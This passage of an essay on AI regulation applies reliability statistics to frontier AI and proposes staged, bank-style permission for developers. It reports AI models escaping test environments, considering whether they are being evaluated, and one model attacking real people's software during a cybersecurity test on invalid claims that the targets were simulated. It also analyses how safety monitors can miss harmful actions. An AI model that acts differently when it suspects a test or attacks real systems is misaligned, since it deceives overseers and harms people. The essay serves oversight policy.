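| Ten developers for ten years | 3% |
| Ten developers for 300 years | 0.1% |

Engineers met this problem long before frontier AI. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that software met the standards for the most dangerous uses, such as a common requirement in civil aviation of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

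t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance of no failure is one half. An observer therefore has to watch a billion hours (about 114,000 years) pass without failure before expecting an even chance of a billion more. Applied to the five developers as a group, the formula gives a 25% chance of a catastrophe in the next year and a 50% chance within three years.

Hardly anyone is that ignorant about AI, and a person with good reasons to think that catastrophes are rare can reasonably expect much better odds. But most of that person's confidence then comes from those reasons, and very little from the record. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who can test a program for only a thousand hours and wants an even chance that it will run for a million. Before the test begins, that person essentially has to believe already that the program will run that long.

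### Why even 18% assumes too much

The 3/n rule assumes that p stays the same, but almost everything at an AI developer changes. A model that was too weak to help with a biological weapon couldn't have caused that kind of catastrophe, so its months without one are not evidence about its successor. If only models from the last six months were capable enough to count, the five developers have a record of 30 developer-months, and the limit rises from 18% a year to 70%.

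The uses of a model also change, and a program's reliability depends on how people use it. Littlewood and Strigini found no way to test software in one environment and predict how reliable it would be in another. A model that answered questions safely for a year may behave differently once a company lets it run for days with access to its own code. Staff change too, and if half of a safety team resigns, the company's clean record partly reflects the work of people who have left.

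Repairs don't necessarily make the old record more reassuring. A repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, and often the only way to find out is to run the repaired system for a long time. The five developers also aren't fully independent, because they use similar training methods and hire from one another. An undiscovered weakness at one may therefore exist at all five.

Of course, p may also be falling as safeguards improve. A supervisor would need some other way to tell whether it is.

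### Evidence to use instead

A regulator could judge how well a developer controls its risks, as bank supervisors do in their yearly cycle of examinations. This would catch a developer that ignores its own alarms, but good procedures don't guarantee a safe product. Under the same assumption of prior ignorance, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose method has produced ten safe models in ten attempts therefore has about a one in twelve chance of failing with the eleventh. This estimate favors the developer, because it assumes the eleventh model is similar to the first ten, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

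A safety case is more ambitious, because the developer has to support each step of its argument with evidence. Suppose a developer argues that its research agents can't do serious damage because a monitor checks every action, and that the monitor missed only one harmful action in 1,000 during tests. The argument assumes that real harmful actions would look like the ones in the tests. If officials see a 10% chance that this is false, and cautiously treat the monitor as useless if it is, the chance that a harmful action gets through is

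0.1 + (0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 10%

This is about a hundred times the figure from the tests. Improving the monitor until it missed one in a million would barely change the answer, so the safety case usefully shows that the developer should work on checking the assumption instead. But the 10% is somebody's opinion, and the developer, which wrote the argument, will probably prefer a smaller number.

Safety cases can also understate risk by multiplying the failure rates of safeguards that don't fail independently. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 100, only one in 10,000 will get past both if their failures are independent, but more will if they tend to miss the same attacks. When separate teams wrote programs for the same task, experimenters found that the programs failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them. An AI model that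 monitors a similarly trained model seems likely to have the same problem.

Stress tests work well where stress has a clear meaning. An engineer who loads a bridge with twice the traffic it will ever carry can trust it on a normal day. Software tends to fail on odd combinations of events rather than under heavy loads, so Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing mainly as a way to find faults, and hardly as a way to measure reliability. A model may resist 10,000 determined attacks on its safeguards and then fail on a strange request that nobody had thought of. Companies can also make the test easier, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

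Stress tests of the company itself may be more informative. As an exercise, a supervisor could announce on a Friday night that someone was copying the model's weights, and time how long the company took to cut off access. The supervisor would also see who had the authority to act and whether anyone argued about the cost. This would partly substitute for watching managers handle a real crisis.

Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so a regulator can count them, but only if the developer notices them first. After the summer's escapes from test environments, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a fourth, from January, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts to share with the research group METR. Anthropic then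 scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

A serious incident went unnoticed for about seven months at a company that was willing to look, and it came to light partly because outsiders were about to see the data. A rise in reports may only mean that a company has started to search properly. A supervisor should therefore ask how the company searched before drawing conclusions from the count, and shouldn't penalise a developer merely for a high count. The count is also hard to interpret because nobody yet knows how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe.

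### Models that suspect a test

Testing a model before release avoids some of these problems, because officials can repeat a test thousands of times on the exact model customers will use. This works only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it does after release.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before their release. AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems were weakening. In the technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some were weakening faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation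 in 96% of cases in one pre-release test.

The 3/n rule shows how much this could matter. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs, the upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. But if the model wondered whether it was being tested in 960 of those runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves when the thought doesn't occur to it, and the limit rises to 3/40, or 7.5%. A cautious supervisor would use the second figure, though it is probably too pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

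Anthropic has some evidence on whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes audits in which investigators looked at the model's internal workings as well as its words. They linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

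It isn't obvious whether tests make models look better or worse than they are. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that models which reasoned more about how they were being judged obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. In this case, the tests made the models look worse. OpenAI also acknowledged that fixed tests cover only known risks, and said it combines them with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for bad behaviour.

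A failed test is still strong evidence. AISI had its own incident in July, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a cybersecurity test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it suspects a simulation.

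A supervisor learns much less from a pass than from a failure. Suppose a safe model always passes a test, and the supervisor initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers that estimate to about 1%. If a dangerous model recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9%. A supervisor could therefore stop a release because of one failed test, but shouldn't approve a release because of one pass. The supervisor should also make tests harder to tell from ordinary work and keep monitoring models after release.

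None of this evidence can show that a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is extremely small, and combining it helps less than one might hope. Later engineers seem to have accepted the same limit for ordinary software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

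Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing systems so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidance at the time didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to add separate protection. For AI, this means limiting the damage a model can do while the evidence about it is still poor.

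### How banks and reactors begin

Bank regulators supervise new banks more strictly than established ones. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, has traditionally expected a new bank to hold capital of at least 8% of its assets for its first three years, while an established bank needs 5% to count as well capitalised. It also examined new banks more often. After the 2008 crisis, when many young banks failed, the FDIC extended the period of extra scrutiny to seven years, then returned it to three in 2016.

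In August 2026, the FDIC changed how it admits new banks. Applicants must first submit a business plan, three years of financial projections, and the names of qualified managers and directors (Gordon Feinblatt, *Maryland Legal Alert for Financial Services*, 2026). Those that meet the legal requirements get a contingent authorisation within 120 days. Approval follows within another 12 months, once they have supplied more information and completed the main steps of setting up the bank (Davis Polk, 2026). The contingent authorisation gives investors some certainty before they pay for everything else.

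A new bank in Britain can start with a restricted stage that the Bank of England calls "mobilisation". This stage is optional. The bank is fully authorised but can hold no more than £50,000 of deposits in total while it finishes hiring staff and building its systems. It sends supervisors its board papers every month. To have the limit lifted, it must show with board-approved documents that it has completed each task, including its plans for recovering from trouble and for closing down while it can still pay its debts. If it makes a material change to its strategy or personnel, regulators will ask questions and probably impose new conditions. If it isn't ready after 12 months, they may remove its authorisation. New banks often underestimate how long they will need, especially for building and testing computer systems.

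Close supervision continues afterwards. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Non-systemic UK banks* (2025), banks between about one and five years old often grow fast, lose money, depend on regular injections of capital, change strategy quickly and have immature controls. Nearly all of that could describe an AI developer. The authority applies the timetable flexibly, and a new bank in an established group can move through it faster.

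Nuclear regulators go further and approve a reactor in stages. The American regulator certified the design used for two new reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, and in 2012 it licensed the company to build and run them. But the company couldn't load fuel into the first until August 2022, when the regulator found that the finished plant met the criteria in its licence. Operators then raised the power in steps, testing along the way, and commercial operation began in July 2023. American rules also allow a prototype when a design has too little test data, and the regulator can restrict where the prototype stands and how it operates during testing.

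*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar sequence for AI, borrowed mainly from aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before training a very large model, and would have to provide an estimate of how the model's abilities would grow and proof that security was in place. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of requirements and the experiments to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would set the conditions for using it.

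Carpenter and Ezell explain in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) why approving a frontier model is harder than approving a drug. A drug regulator evaluates a clearly defined molecule, can see that a trial is taking place, and mostly knows what could go wrong. Harms such as liver damage are common enough for ordinary statistics to work. A frontier model is harder to define as a product because developers keep modifying it and other companies build on it. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on its worst harms, either. These are good reasons not to treat approval as a certificate of safety, but they are weaker objections to a permission that starts with tight limits and that officials can revoke.

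### A staged permission

A staged permission for AI should cover a specific developer at a specific level of capability. If it depended only on the company's age, OpenAI would soon count as established, even when it trained a model that could do things no earlier model could. A minor update to a familiar model could pass through the stages in days, but a much more capable model would have to start again at the first stage.

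| Stage | What the developer may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | Train and test the model on isolated systems | Officials have repeated the main tests; outside experts have failed to steal the weights; the company has a funded plan for its own failure |
| Restricted | Let named staff and vetted customers use it; agents can't alter training code or reach the open internet | Monitors catch planted faults; a large number of sessions pass without a serious breach; the company reports near misses promptly |
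| General | Sell it widely and use it internally, under continued supervision | Publishing the weights needs a separate decision |

The limits have to restrict the harm that a model can do, so they shouldn't copy bank limits too closely. A £50,000 cap on deposits works because a bank can't lose more of its customers' money than it holds. But a model with only 100 users is still dangerous if one of them wants to make a biological weapon. Vetting users and blocking certain subjects would reduce that risk more than capping the number of users. For loss of control, the most useful limits are on what the model can access, such as the internet, the company's code and its own weights.

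The evidence for relaxing the limits should come mostly from events common enough to count. Catastrophes are too rare, but the 3/n rule works quite well for small failures. If examiners secretly plant 300 harmful actions among an agent's records and the company's monitors catch all of them, the monitors probably miss fewer than 1% of actions like those. If three million sessions pass without a serious breach, the rate of such breaches is probably below one in a million. A developer with many customers could collect that many sessions in a few days, but the estimate would be reliable only if the monitors were good enough to notice a breach and the sessions resembled later use.

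Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, so it would make sense to let a developer propose its own evidence, as long as officials decide whether that evidence is enough. The supervisor should also face a deadline, much shorter than the FDIC's 120 days, because a company could lose its lead while waiting for a permission that nobody has formally refused.

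Some events should restore the earlier limits automatically:

- a test or an internal project shows a dangerous ability that the developer hadn't predicted
- someone steals weights or gets unauthorised access to them
- the company discovers a serious incident that its monitors missed
- the developer makes a major change to its training method or gives its agents much more freedom
- the head of safety leaves, control of the company changes, or its cash falls below an agreed level.

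An official could lift the limits the same day, but would have to give written reasons. This means that whoever wants to relax the limits has to justify doing so, the reverse of what happened at Silicon Valley Bank. Companies might hide events that trigger limits, so the limits should be shorter and lighter when the developer itself reports the event, for the same reason that a company that confesses should pay a smaller fine.

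Carpenter and Ezell give one reason to think developers would cooperate. Drug companies earn most of their profits from their newest products, so even a rich company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next product. AI developers depend at least as heavily on new models.

Unlike every other step, publishing a model's weights can't be undone once people have copied them. A supervisor can't restore a limit on a model that runs on someone else's computer. The evidence for publishing should therefore be considerably stronger than for general sale, and it should cover what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

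### When a developer is unstable or fails

Financial trouble can make a company less safe long before it goes bankrupt. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in cash and loses $2 billion a month, so it can last ten months. If a supervisor delays its next model and the lost sales double its losses, it can last only five. Its managers will be under strong pressure to release the model, and the supervisor may hesitate to order a long delay that could bankrupt the company.

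A useful capital requirement would therefore make developers hold enough cash to survive a delay. A supervisor could require each developer to show that it could withhold its newest model for six months, still pay its security and safety staff, and meet its contracts for computing power. In the example, six months of doubled losses would cost $24 billion, so the company would be $4 billion short. It could raise more money or spend less. The requirement would make an order to delay a release more believable, although the developer still couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic.

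Rapid growth causes problems that are harder to notice. A company that doubles its staff in a year has many people who don't know whom to tell about a strange test result, and its systems for controlling access may lag behind its hiring. Supervisors could look for these problems directly, for example by checking how many former employees can still reach sensitive systems.

Leadership can change even faster. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back in charge within five days. Nothing disastrous happened to the models, but a supervisor would have wanted to know that weekend who could order a shutdown, whether the security staff were still at work, and what would happen if most of the company moved to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. A developer should name deputies in advance for ordering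 a shutdown and running security, and tell the supervisor within hours if any of them leaves.

A developer could also fail outright, and its creditors could then press for a sale of its model weights. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, its administrators sold its stake in Anthropic. The biggest buyer in the first large sale, in 2024, was a company owned by an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. That company bought shares, which gave it no access to Anthropic's models, whereas a buyer of weights would get the model itself.

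British banks have to plan, while they are still healthy, how they would close down, and AI developers could do the same. A plan would list every copy of the weights and everyone with access to them. It would name the staff who would get bonuses for staying to guard them, and set aside money for this where creditors couldn't touch it. If security and a reduced service cost $100 million a month, six months would cost $600 million. The plan would also identify which customers need time to switch, and at least one other company that could run the model for them. Someone would have to shut down, in an orderly way, any AI agents still working when the company failed, and cancel their passwords and access to other systems.

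A bankruptcy court normally tries to get as much as it can for the creditors, so legislators would have to give the supervisor the right to veto a sale of model weights, and perhaps to order their deletion if no safe buyer appeared. However, nobody can prove that an employee or a thief didn't keep a copy. Rehearsing the plan every year would show whether it worked, and would probably reveal copies that the company had forgotten about.

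### Whether entry controls protect incumbents

A small company trying to catch up with OpenAI or Google might reasonably suspect that these requirements were designed to stop it. Established companies can afford lawyers, exit funds and months of tests. They may also help to write the requirements, and they gain sales while a rival is held in a restricted stage.

American banking gives this objection some support. According to S&P Global, 18 states have had no activity to form new banks since 2008. Oregon, where only 12 banks are headquartered, has offered tax relief to attract a new one. American Banker's *Will the slow pace of new bank formation pick up in 2026?* describes capital costs as one of the obstacles. Congress evidently thought the process was too slow, since it told the banking agencies in a recent housing law to streamline applications (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). But low interest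 rates also made it hard for small banks to earn money during much of this period, so the entry rules can't be the only cause.

Britain introduced mobilisation partly to help newcomers. Previously, a new bank had to pay for staff and computer systems without knowing whether regulators would let it open. New banks have told the Bank of England that early authorisation lets them raise money and invest with far more confidence. Staged permission could do the same for an AI company if the first stage were quick to obtain and the conditions for the next were public.

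The rules are most likely to protect incumbents from competition if incumbents are exempt. A law that put only new developers through stages would be unfair, and also dangerous, since existing developers will usually be the first to train a more capable model. If every company has to pass the same stages at the same level of capability, the leaders go first and pay for working out the tests, and later companies have a clearer idea of what to expect. The supervisor could publish the test methods without revealing the leaders' secrets.

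The cost would depend heavily on where the threshold was set. A $20 million compliance bill would add 2% to a $1 billion training project but 20% to a $100 million one. A company at the frontier could bear the expense, while one well behind it might give up. This is a good argument for exempting less capable models from the scheme and for paying for some tests from an industry fund.

The objection is strongest for companies that publish their weights. Some newcomers compete this way because developers can build on an open model without paying the largest companies for access. Staged permission would make their business slower and riskier than selling access to a model on a company's own computers. Better administration wouldn't remove this disadvantage, because publication can't be undone. A supervisor could reduce it by approving publication quickly once equally capable models had been in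 wide use for some time without serious trouble, though it would still be relying on a short record.
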